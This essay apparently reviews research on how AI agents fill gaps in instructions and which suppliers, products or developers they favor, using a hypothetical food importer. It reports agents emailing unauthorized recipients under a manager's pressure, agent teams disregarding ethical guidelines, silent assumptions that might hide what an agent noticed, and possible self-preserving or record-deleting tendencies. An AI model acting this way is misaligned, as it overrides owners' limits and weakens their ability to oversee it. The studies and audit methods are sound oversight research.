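Most of these provisions resemble a rule or baseline that lawyers and researchers already use.

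| What the developer wants | Document | Closest rule or baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Infer from context what these people want | Both | Tailored default |
| Follow relevant social norms | Model Spec | Majoritarian default |
| Avoid high-stakes actions the principals would prohibit | Constitution | Hypothetical bargain, used only to forbid |
| Limit side effects, or choose what is easy to reverse | Both | Inaction |
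| Ask when the principals' wishes are unclear | Both | An agent's duty to ask |
| Stay within firm safety limits | Both | Immutable rule |

The list does not include a penalty default. Telling an agent to ask about missing instructions serves a similar purpose, but the agent loses nothing by guessing unless its developer penalizes guessing in training.

Both companies also address the importer's choice of computing supplier, at least indirectly. Anthropic wants Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises or helps people, except to avoid harming the company. OpenAI commits to optimizing its models' responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. An agent that followed either principle would not favor its developer, but would still have no rule for choosing between two equal offers.

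### What the product adds

Software that runs an AI agent usually gives the model a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes before anything the user writes. Some of these prompts specify how readily the agent should ask for clarification. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, by the software company nilenso, quotes the prompts of several coding agents as they stood in February 2026.

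OpenAI told the general-purpose models in Codex CLI to keep going until the task was completely resolved, and to resolve it themselves as far as they could before returning to the user. Anthropic gave the model in Claude Code a tool for asking questions and encouraged it to use the tool to clarify ambiguous instructions. Cursor told its agent to "state assumptions and continue" unless something blocked it. Google required the agent in Gemini CLI to confirm any significant action beyond the clear scope of the request when a person was present. When nobody was present, the agent had to use its best judgment and avoid asking for more information.

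The importer's owners may never have thought about how often their agents should ask for direction, but the product's maker has probably decided it for them, in a text they have not read and might not be able to find. The prompt for OpenAI's specialized coding model no longer contained the passages about persistence, and nilenso suspects that OpenAI had trained the behavior into the model.

### Missing goals and missing rules

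In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when part of an instruction is missing or ambiguous. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs, and prepared seven versions of each. One version had full instructions. Each of the others left one part ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits). Five models tried every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that passes a model its information and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs.

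A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed all the constraints in the full instructions. With full instructions, 76.5 percent of runs succeeded.

| What was unclear | Success if ambiguous | Success if missing | Estimated gain from asking (ambiguous, missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.6, 24.1 points |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 6.6, 9.6 points |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 3.1, 3.2 points |

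The last row is the most relevant to faithfulness. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents finished the task in 77.5 percent of runs, slightly more often than with full instructions. But only 4.7 percent of runs complied with the omitted constraints, and none of those finished the task.

This is a little unfair to the agents, since Huang and colleagues marked them against rules they had not seen. In one scheduling task, the full instructions barred the agent from certain private material, and the version without constraints left out that rule. A new employee might also have used the material in good conscience. Still, the importer could have the same problem if its owners would object to an agent reading the payroll but never said so. An agent might open the payroll to find a driver's telephone number and finish its job perfectly, and the owners could not tell from the finished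 job what it had read.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these experiments. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the same task with full instructions. The estimated gain averages about 15 points for goals, 8 for context and 3 for constraints.

Answers about constraints may still be valuable despite the small gain, because under this method a run could improve only if the agent asked. Success was zero when constraints were missing and 76.5 percent with full instructions, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4 percent of the runs with missing constraints. The same arithmetic gives roughly 30 percent when the goal was missing. Both figures assume that the runs with questions were otherwise typical. A missing goal is hard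 to overlook because the agent doesn't know what to produce, whereas instructions that lack a prohibition can still look complete. The gaps that should worry the importer's owners most, such as those about deleting messages or choosing a supplier, are mostly missing prohibitions.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of the runs with incomplete instructions, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5 and 10.7 percent. Because one harness accounts for most of the difference, this is weak evidence about harnesses in general, but it does show that two firms using the same model could receive very different numbers of questions.

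### How often agents ask when somebody answers

In another experiment, agents could ask about missing details. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and ran agents on the incomplete versions to see how much each detail mattered. Of the 285 versions they kept, agents always failed on some, sometimes succeeded on others, and reliably worked out the missing detail in the rest. A second language model, which had the original instructions, played the user and answered the agents' questions.

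Claude Opus 4.5 completed all of the original tasks that used online tools. On the incomplete versions, it succeeded at least once in three tries on 47 percent when it couldn't ask questions and on 78 percent when it could, so asking recovered a little over half of the loss.

The models differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs on the tasks with online tools, whereas Gemini 3 Flash never asked on software repairs. These models are about a year old, so the exact rates are out of date. In 38 percent of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked anything, it asked unnecessary questions. On software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the four models when there was no user to ask, and its score did not improve when there was one.

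Pu and colleagues then changed how they described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one version, the user was sitting beside the agent and waiting to answer questions. In another, the user was a busy executive, and the agent was to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the number of questions fell from 266 with the attentive user to 124 with the executive. The gain from asking, measured as the share of intermediate steps completed, fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. The attentive user's 142 additional questions therefore added 8.9 points, a little under half as much per question as the 124 put to the executive.

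The agent seems to have cut the less valuable questions first, as busy owners would hope. But the importer's owners might write such an instruction to avoid questions about prawns, without realizing that it could also discourage questions about suppliers. An agent that treats a choice between two equal offers as a minor detail would be following the instruction.

Agents' performance also depends on whether information is vague or missing. Pu and colleagues noticed that vague words, such as "the file", could hurt performance more than deleting the detail, because agents made confident wrong assumptions. In AM-Bench, missing information did more damage than ambiguous information. But when Huang and colleagues accounted for the answers agents might have received, estimated success was higher with missing goals (36.6 percent) than with ambiguous ones (31.6 percent). The two results are consistent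 if agents notice a missing goal more readily than a vague one and therefore ask about it more often.

### Answers that arrive too late

An agent can also ask the right question at the wrong time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW, prevented the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing detail at fixed points in the work. They measured each point as a share of the actions the agent usually needed with full instructions. The clearest results came from tasks with online tools. The table gives the share of tasks on which agents succeeded at least once in three tries.

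| When the missing detail arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An "input" here is something like the name of the database to use. Agents can often find that out by looking around, so a late answer about an input wastes less of their work than a late answer about the goal, which may come after they have finished the wrong thing.

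These figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their own software repair results, agents that learned the goal after 90 percent of the work succeeded on 71 percent of tasks, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it. Late questions may harm the importer more than a programmer, because code is easy to rewrite while a business often can't undo its earlier steps. The importer's agents might negotiate with one computing supplier for two weeks and ask the owners just before signing, when the other supplier's offer has expired.

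Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents chose to ask during 300 sessions at a simulated software company. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In Pu and colleagues' experiment at the same simulated company, the three models asked in 87, 79 and 32 percent of runs, respectively. The experiments differed in their selection of tasks and other details, which was apparently enough to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate more than threefold. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a published rate as normal for a model and call the importer's agents secretive for falling below it.

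### Asking, assuming and filling the gap silently

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell its principal what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts how often research agents do this. These agents search the web and write long reports with citations.

Wen and colleagues first collected questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent over two weeks. The researchers often reworded a question after a disappointing answer, and in 176 of 203 cases the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. They then removed similar information from questions in three benchmarks, gave the questions to three agents, and sorted the runs into those where the agent asked, those where it stated an assumption and proceeded, and those where it showed no awareness that anything was missing.

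The agents rarely asked for the missing information. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, asking in 18.1 percent of its runs on the most incomplete questions in one benchmark. It stated an assumption in another 7.6 percent of those runs and showed no awareness that anything was missing in 74.3 percent. DR Tulu, a smaller agent, almost never asked, but in a different benchmark it stated an assumption in about half of its runs on the most incomplete questions.

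Wen and colleagues found no significant fall in citation accuracy across the experiment, so a reader who checked the reports' sources would usually have found nothing wrong. But a report could still miss what the user wanted. One question was about using a drug in mist form to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out of the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the user wanted fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

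In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it seemed unaware that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious omissions, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. The comparison therefore can't show that stating an assumption does harm.

A stated assumption matters for judging an organization because it lets the owners respond. Suppose the importer's agents write, "You gave no instruction about old messages, so we will delete them after 30 days." The guess may be no better than an unstated one, but the owners can correct it or knowingly let it stand. If the agents ask first, the owners can decide before anything is lost. If the agents start deleting without asking or saying so, the owners can do neither.

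If the agents met 150 gaps a day that the owners would care about, and behaved as GPT-5.4 did on those most incomplete questions, they would ask the owners 27 questions, state 11 assumptions, and say nothing about the other 112 gaps. Rates for research questions may not apply to a food importer, but even a much better agent would leave dozens of gaps unmentioned.

Agents may also be silent about an omission for different reasons. Wen and colleagues had a language model sort the runs by what the agents wrote in their reasoning and answers, so an agent that noticed an omission but wrote nothing about it would count as unaware. The experiment therefore can't separate agents that missed the omission by mistake from agents that noticed it and may be hiding something.

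### An audience nobody had defined

In all of these tasks, the user was either cooperative or absent. Voroshilov tested an agent whose manager kept pushing for more. The agent worked for a fictional asset management firm in Hong Kong with 415 contacts, and had to send clients a quarterly update. Only 14 of the contacts were current clients with the right investor status who had agreed to receive marketing.

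In half the runs, the agent's standing instructions listed those three conditions. In the other half, they stated only that it helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, so the agent had to work out for itself whom it could write to. After the agent's first attempt, the manager sent up to six messages complaining that there were too few recipients. None of these messages lifted a condition or named a new group to contact.

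The agent wrote to people outside the authorized group in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were stated and in 13 of 15 when they were not. In the worst run without them, it reached 220 people. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 400 such comparisons. The agent could ask questions, but the manager replied with lines like "Whatever you think is best", similar to what busy owners often write.

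Even with the conditions stated, the agent searched for people outside the group in every run, though it usually decided against writing to them. An auditor who read the sent emails would have missed this. The auditor would also have missed the breaches, because each of those emails was a proper update with correct figures, sent to someone who shouldn't have received it. The searches showed that the agent was considering outside recipients before it had sent anything, which is one reason for the importer's owners to keep records of rejected options as well as completed actions.

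Checking each email's recipients against the authorized group just before sending stopped every breach, even without the written conditions. But this check only works if somebody has already defined the group, so it can't supply a missing instruction.

Voroshilov never tested the vague instructions without pressure from the manager, so it is unclear how much harm they would have done alone. The main runs used only one model. Voroshilov also designed the messages and scored the results, and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

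### Training agents to ask

Agents can learn to ask better questions. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method based on the value of each question to the agent that asks it. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveler has to arrive would help it choose, whereas asking which airline she prefers would only reveal something about her.

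For a possible question z, the method estimates

value of asking z = expected result after asking z − expected result of carrying on

where carrying on includes any questions the agent would ask later by itself. If the value is positive, the agent asks. This is close to the earlier comparison between the expected loss from a wrong guess and the cost of a question, except that the agent learns the numbers from experience. In training, it plays out the same situation several times, sometimes asking first and sometimes not, and compares the results. It has to keep doing so as it improves, because a question loses value once the agent can manage without it and gains value once the agent gets better at using the answer.

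With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings. On one set of travel-planning tasks, it scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the next-best method and 26.7 percent for the untrained model. It was right about whether a request was incomplete 84 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for the next best.

Recognizing that a request is incomplete is easier than supplying what is missing. On one set of questions with missing information, the trained agent answered 48 percent correctly but resolved every missing point in only 35 percent, so it must have answered some correctly with points still unresolved. Owners who judged their agents only by results would count those lucky guesses as good service.

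The users in this training were simulated. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 76 people, who tried in 456 sessions to get an AI image generator to match a reference picture. They matched the pictures better, with fewer questions and in less time, when the assistant was trained to ask about the details that mattered most.

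Both methods require scoring the result against what the user wanted. An image can be compared with a reference picture, and a simulated traveler has a fixed arrival deadline. But the importer's agents can't replay the port closure with and without asking a question, and the owners may never decide which outcome they would have preferred. Owners could still use past decisions for training, but the agents would learn mostly about questions the owners had already thought to answer.

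### From single tasks to an organization

As with Arbel and Hoffman's hidden clauses, the researchers in these experiments know the right answer, and a simulated user can supply it at once. The importer's owners, however, may have no answer about the closed port, or two different ones. The experiments can't show whether an agent would recognize that kind of gap, where even a timely, clear question might get the reply "I don't know."

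They also test one task at a time, so they can't show whether an agent would ask about a whole series of small computing contracts. In an organization with several agents, a question may also never reach the owners. A purchasing agent may ask the lead agent which supplier to use, get a confident answer and carry on. A count of questions would include this one, even though the owners never heard it.

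Evidence from working agents is thin. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is encouraging because it suggests that the agent raises some matters its users would not have caught. But Claude Code's users are often at the keyboard, and the comparison leaves out the gaps that Claude Code filled without stopping. To count those, somebody would have to review a sample of an agent's decisions and ask its principals which ones they had ever addressed.

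## Which options AI agents favor when the choice is left to them

Owners can find out what their agents tend to choose even if they cannot review every choice the agents make without asking them. Researchers do this by giving an agent the same kind of open choice many times and counting its answers. If the agent favors some options over others, it makes sense to ask who gains from that preference.

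| Lean | Who or what gains | Example at the importer |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The seller of a familiar product | The agents always book through one freight website, though others are as good |
| Developer-favoring | The company that developed the model | The agents buy more of its computing than a neutral buyer would |
| Goal-favoring | The target the owners set | The agents stop keeping records, which do nothing for the 12 percent margin |
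| Self-favoring | The organization or its agents | The agents hold back more cash than the owners want |

So far, "self-favoring" has included choices that favor the developer. The table separates the two because the evidence about developer-favoring choices is much better. A lean can fit two rows, since "habit" describes why an agent chooses something and the other labels describe what the choice serves.

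### Familiar products

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code open-ended requests that named no product, such as "how do i deploy this?" They used three Claude models and four small software projects, and could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

In some categories, Claude Code chose the same product nearly every time. It picked GitHub Actions, which tests code automatically, in 152 of 162 cases (94 percent). It chose Stripe for payments 91 percent of the time, and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made interface parts, 90 percent of the time in its category. In 88 responses, it never made Redux, a well-known tool for managing an app's data, its first choice, although it mentioned Redux 23 times.

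These shares do not by themselves show that the models favor certain products, because the study has no baseline, such as how often good engineers would choose the same ones. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a tool's quality from that of how often it appears in the models' training text. They also had Claude Code extract the choices from its own responses, and the code already in a project determined some of the answers. The three models agreed on the top product in 18 of 20 categories, but they come from one developer and share much of their training data.

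Their company, Amplifying, sells toolmakers measurements of how often coding agents choose their products. It therefore has an interest in showing that agents' choices matter, but no obvious interest in which products they choose.

Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* reports that Claude Code's standing instructions name no products and tell it to follow the patterns in existing code. A new project has no patterns to follow, so the model falls back on what was common in its training text. Rewording a request left the choice unchanged about 76 percent of the time. Toolmakers can still influence the agents by writing documentation for AI models or publishing instructions that agents read as they work. A freight company could similarly win more of the importer's business by making its website easier for agents to read, without offering a better service.

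Claude Code's most common single choice was to write the feature itself rather than use a product, which it did in 252 cases, or 12 percent. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these cases by hand and judged about 80 percent genuine. That suggests a true figure of around 200, which is still more than the number of times Claude Code chose GitHub Actions.

It is unclear who benefits from this tendency to write custom code. The owner avoids a subscription but has more code to maintain. Anthropic may earn more, because custom code takes longer to write and some customers pay by usage. If the importer's agents wrote their own stock-tracking program, the owners might also find it harder to replace the agents, since nobody else would know how the program worked. The study can't show whether any of these effects influenced the choice.

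### Choosing by the seller's name

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of a product from the effect of its name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web to answer 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The study compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position.

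All 12 models favored some websites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. All of them preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the worse item won (median) |
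|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The source's name accounted for part of the effect. The preferences weakened when the researchers hid web addresses and source names. They also swapped the displayed sources of two equally suitable items without changing the titles or descriptions. On average, every model chose an item more often when it carried a preferred source's name, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points depending on the model and type of search.

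A seller's name can be a good reason to choose an offer. The importer's owners might accept a slightly worse offer from a supplier that gives refunds without arguing. Song and colleagues judged the items only by their titles and short descriptions, so some of the 68 percent may reflect sensible caution about certain sellers.

But the agents also used names to guess at missing facts. When a product's price was missing, some justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preferred shop's share in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. So the importer could do more good by getting complete quotations before its agents compare suppliers than by telling the agents to be impartial.

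Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. The training always rewarded the better product, but in 80 percent of the examples that product carried one particular shop's name. Afterward, the models chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time even when the products were equally good, up from about half before training. When the shop's name appeared on the better product in only 20 percent of examples, the models learned to avoid that shop.

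Nobody had rewarded the models for favoring a shop, so training that rewards only good choices can still produce a bias toward one. Training on balanced examples can also remove such a bias. Before this training, the three models chose Amazon over rival shops 54 to 63 percent of the time when the two options were equal, and afterward the rate fell to between 50 and 52 percent.

Whether an agent's preference matters to its owners also depends on how they would choose without the agent. Amazon's BuyBox algorithm, which picks a seller for each product, heavily favors goods that Amazon sells or ships. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that language models choosing among the same sellers give price and ratings more weight than the BuyBox does. An agent with some odd preferences might still serve a buyer better than the shop's own recommendation.

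### Purchases that benefit the developer

Walmart and Booking.com did not develop the models that prefer them. Coding agents, however, often choose between services that include their own developer's.

Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same requests to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex recommended Statsig, a service for testing new features that OpenAI owns, 27 percent of the time, while Claude Code never recommended it. *AI Coding Agents Favor Tools Owned by Their Parent Companies*, an article on the site AI Productivity, describes Claude Code as also favoring its parent company's tools, such as the JavaScript runtime Bun.

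With only two agents, it is unclear which one is unusual. Claude Code might have avoided Statsig because a rival owns it, in which case the gap between the agents overstates Codex's preference for Statsig. That preference could also predate the acquisition, since a developer may buy a company whose product its agents already use.

Amplifying (2026) has since found that Dots, another OpenAI agent, defaults to OpenAI's own platform when it builds apps. OpenAI gains from this. According to its help page *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, building a site counts toward the customer's Codex usage, and OpenAI meters hosting separately, though it currently waives hosting charges for enterprise customers. The customer may gain too. When Amplifying gave the same request to Dots and an agent called Muse, Dots published its apps through ChatGPT Sites, while Muse built servers and databases but never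 finished making its apps public. The default could also come from OpenAI's product design rather than from any preference in the model.

The best evidence of developer-favoring comes from Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* They set 20 kinds of programming task that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation, and several large companies offered a suitable one. Ten of the models had ties to one of those companies. Three others, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had none and served as the baseline:

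lean = share of choices going to the model's own company − share the unaffiliated models give that company

In one example, a task about passing messages between programs, Amazon's models used Amazon's service and all the other models used Google's. Amazon's models therefore show a large lean toward their own company on this task, but Google's models show none, because models with no tie to Google also chose Google's service.

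Six of the ten affiliated models favored their own company to a statistically significant degree when they wrote a single piece of code. In most cases, the preference was larger when the models worked as agents and built a ten-file project.

| Model | Company it favored | Single piece of code | Ten-file project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 | 30.8 |
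| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | 7.9 | 18.2 |

All seven affiliated models that Catal and colleagues tested as agents favored their own company. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned slightly away from Google in single pieces of code but toward it by 16.3 points in whole projects. An owner who tested a model on isolated questions could therefore miss a preference that appears when the model works alone.

Agents tended to keep using the company they chose first. In the runs where Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in its first file, it picked Google for about 90 percent of the choices in later files on unrelated tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus started with Alibaba in only 4.5 percent of runs, but in those runs it picked Alibaba for 78 percent of the later choices. Keeping to one company can be sensible, since the owner then has one account and one bill. It also means that the later choices add little evidence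 about the agent beyond the first one.

Listing the alternatives in the request didn't reliably reduce the models' lean. In whole projects, it cut Nova Pro's lean from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6. The importer's owners could not assume that their agents would choose impartially just because the agents had looked at several offers.

Comparing a model with models unaffiliated with its developer removes any bias they all share. This is the right way to test whether a model favors its own developer, but it doesn't show what the owners would want. If every model overuses Google's services because the training text mentions them so often, the comparison won't reveal the overuse.

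Catal and colleagues warn that their results show what the models chose but not whether the bias was intended. A company's model may have seen more examples of that company's services used well, which would have the same effect as the invented shops in Song and colleagues' training experiment. The importer's money goes to the developer whether or not the developer intended the bias, so the cause matters less to the importer's owners than it does to the remedy. Balanced training examples could correct an accidental bias, but a developer that wanted the bias would have little reason to use them.

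### Doing what the instructions mention

Agents can also neglect whatever their goal leaves out. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked the two agents to build a web app with logins, file uploads and administrator controls. The requests left most security decisions open. Each agent built the app three times in each of two programming frameworks, for 12 sessions in all.

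Ong and Vikati then ran 33 tests on each app, eight of them for protections that nobody had requested. All 12 apps passed three of these eight, including one that checked whether an attacker could reach files outside the permitted folder. Three apps rejected the one-letter password "a". None limited repeated login attempts or sent any of three standard security headers. Automated scanners found no problems in any app's code because they looked for errors in the existing code and did not detect missing protections.

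Twelve sessions are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the pattern resembles what Huang and colleagues found when they removed constraints from instructions. The only benefit of leaving login limits out of an app is that the agent finishes sooner.

The framework made more difference than the agent. On the protections that Ong and Vikati requested, both agents scored above 90 percent in FastAPI and about 74 percent in Next.js. About half of the gap came from checks that FastAPI supplies automatically. The importer's owners could likewise choose a message system that keeps everything unless a person changes the setting, so that keeping records wouldn't depend on their agents.

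### Teams that pursue the goal harder

Dividing work among several agents can strengthen their tendency to favor the goal. Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents did better on business goals than single agents but followed the developer's guidelines less closely. Ten of the 12 tasks were requests for business proposals, based on cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. One of these asked for help growing a regional bank, which the lender Countrywide had tried to do through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

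An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against criteria drawn from Anthropic's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and refusals received a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

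The transcripts suggest two causes. A manager agent split the work into narrow tasks, and the agents responsible for financial projections or web searches didn't consider ethics. Agents that did raise concerns had little influence, because others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. On the software tasks, reviewers often approved work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

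The newer Claude Opus 4.5 mostly closed the gap, except on the news task. The table shows the single agent's advantage in following the specification, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, false stories attracted more readers. Opus 4.5 recommended fewer of them than Opus 4.1 did, both alone and in a team, but the difference between single agents and teams stayed the same. Improving each agent's behavior therefore doesn't guarantee that a team will behave as well as one agent.

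Claude Sonnet 4's gap was about as large as Opus 4.1's. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap for the two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams had trouble with basics such as sending emails in the right format. When the researchers graded the OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, they found differences in only some scenarios.

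The teams' proposals served the client's stated goal and brought the agents no money or authority, so the agents were favoring the goal rather than themselves. The proposals also departed from the developer's rules, though not necessarily from what the client wanted. A client who cared only about growth might have preferred the team's plan, but most owners would not want a plan for which regulators had already punished another company.

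The importer's lead agent could cause the same problem by telling a sub-agent to cut storage costs. The sub-agent might delete the old messages without considering that the owners need them to check on the agents. Each agent would have done its assigned job, but the organization would be harder to supervise.

### Favoring themselves

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether language models favor themselves. They gave the models lists of good and bad words and asked them to match each word with one of two AI models. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all matched their own names with the good words.

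The effect disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where it wasn't told which model it was. The effect returned when they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT. When they falsely told it that it was Gemini, it preferred Gemini.

Lehr and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on important business decisions. In one case, the models rated an applicant for marketing manager who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. The others concerned security software and a medical chatbot, each built on a particular model. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave a significantly higher rating to the option associated with whichever model they had been led to think they were.

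The differences were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to the applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. Instructions to be neutral barely reduced these differences, which can still decide a close contest.

These results are harder to interpret as self-interest than the title suggests. When its instructions called it Gemini, GPT-4o gave a score of 5.88 to security software built on Gemini and 5.60 to software built on GPT. Choosing the Gemini software would have benefited neither GPT-4o nor OpenAI. The preference followed the name in the instructions, so an auditor can test for it easily. The importer's owners could change the model name in their agents' instructions and see whether the choice of computing supplier changed too.

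Both models in the business experiments are now old. Catal and colleagues tested newer models on actual programming choices and still found a tendency to favor the models' own developers. But they didn't change what the models believed about their identity, so the cause could be different from the one in the business experiments.

AI models used in hiring may favor résumés they wrote themselves. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common, had several models write their own versions, and then had the same models judge the résumés. After controlling for quality, the major models showed a measured bias of 67 to 82 percent toward their own versions over the human-written ones. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent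 more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

Results were more mixed when the models compared their own writing with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. Part of the bias may therefore be a preference for AI writing in general. The bias benefits applicants with the right software, and perhaps the developer that sells it. If the importer's agents were hiring a warehouse manager, they could pass over the best candidate because she wrote her application without AI.

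In this study, telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17 to 63 percent. The neutral instructions that Lehr and colleagues tried did not work.

Controlled experiments provide evidence of habits, developer-favoring and goal-favoring. The self-preference experiments show that models can favor their own name and writing, which is only one part of self-favoring. They did not test whether agents favor options that would give them more money, more authority or protection from being replaced. Lehr and colleagues cite other work that points to self-preserving tendencies in some models, and suggest that a learned link between "self" and "good" might contribute to them.

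An experiment to test whether agents favor themselves would have to rule out other reasons for their choices. If deleting old messages saves money, agents may delete them only to increase the owners' profit. Researchers could make keeping and deleting cost the same, then compare how often agents delete messages that would help the owners check on the agents and how often they delete messages that would not. Agents that deleted both kinds equally often would probably be following a habit. If they mainly deleted messages that could expose their mistakes, habit or profit would not easily explain it.

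## Statistical tests for self-favoring across many unaddressed decisions

An experimenter can give an agent the same choice hundreds of times, but the importer's owners have only the choices their agents have already made. If two suppliers make equal offers and the agents pick the developer of their own model, nobody can fault them, since a coin toss would pick it half the time. But a coin would pick it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. If the agents do this, each purchase is still easy to defend on its own, though the ten together suggest that something other than chance decided them.

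Economists applied this reasoning to American executives in the 2000s, and investigators later checked some of the results.

### Stock options dated at the bottom

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. The lower that price, the more the option is worth. Shareholders had to approve companies' option plans, but the standard plans did not specify whether a company could choose a grant date that had already passed, according to Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*. This left room for backdating, in which a company looks back over recent weeks, finds the day with the lowest price and records the grant as if it had made it then.

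Lie collected 5,977 option grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. He focused on 1,668 that did not follow a yearly schedule, because companies could choose those dates most easily. For each grant he calculated the shares' abnormal return, which is their actual return minus the return a standard model predicted from market-wide movements. The abnormal return averaged -3 percent over the 30 trading days before a grant, 2 percent over the ten days after it, and almost another 2 percent over the next twenty. Around scheduled grants, the fall and the rise were only about 1 percent each.

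Executives could have produced this pattern with honestly dated grants, by arranging them just before good news they knew was coming. Lie therefore also looked at the part of the returns that came from the stock market as a whole, which executives are unlikely to be able to predict. Compared with random dates at the same companies, this part was also unusually low before grants and unusually high after them. Lie concluded that, unless executives could forecast short-term market movements, companies had set at least some of the grant dates in hindsight.

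In *Misconceptions about Backdating and Probability*, Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues, economists at the consultancy NERA, objected to the random baseline. A company might prefer to grant options when it thinks its shares are undervalued, or might grant them as a bonus for meeting a production deadline that it then announces. In either case, its grants could precede price rises more often than random dates do, even if nobody had altered a date.

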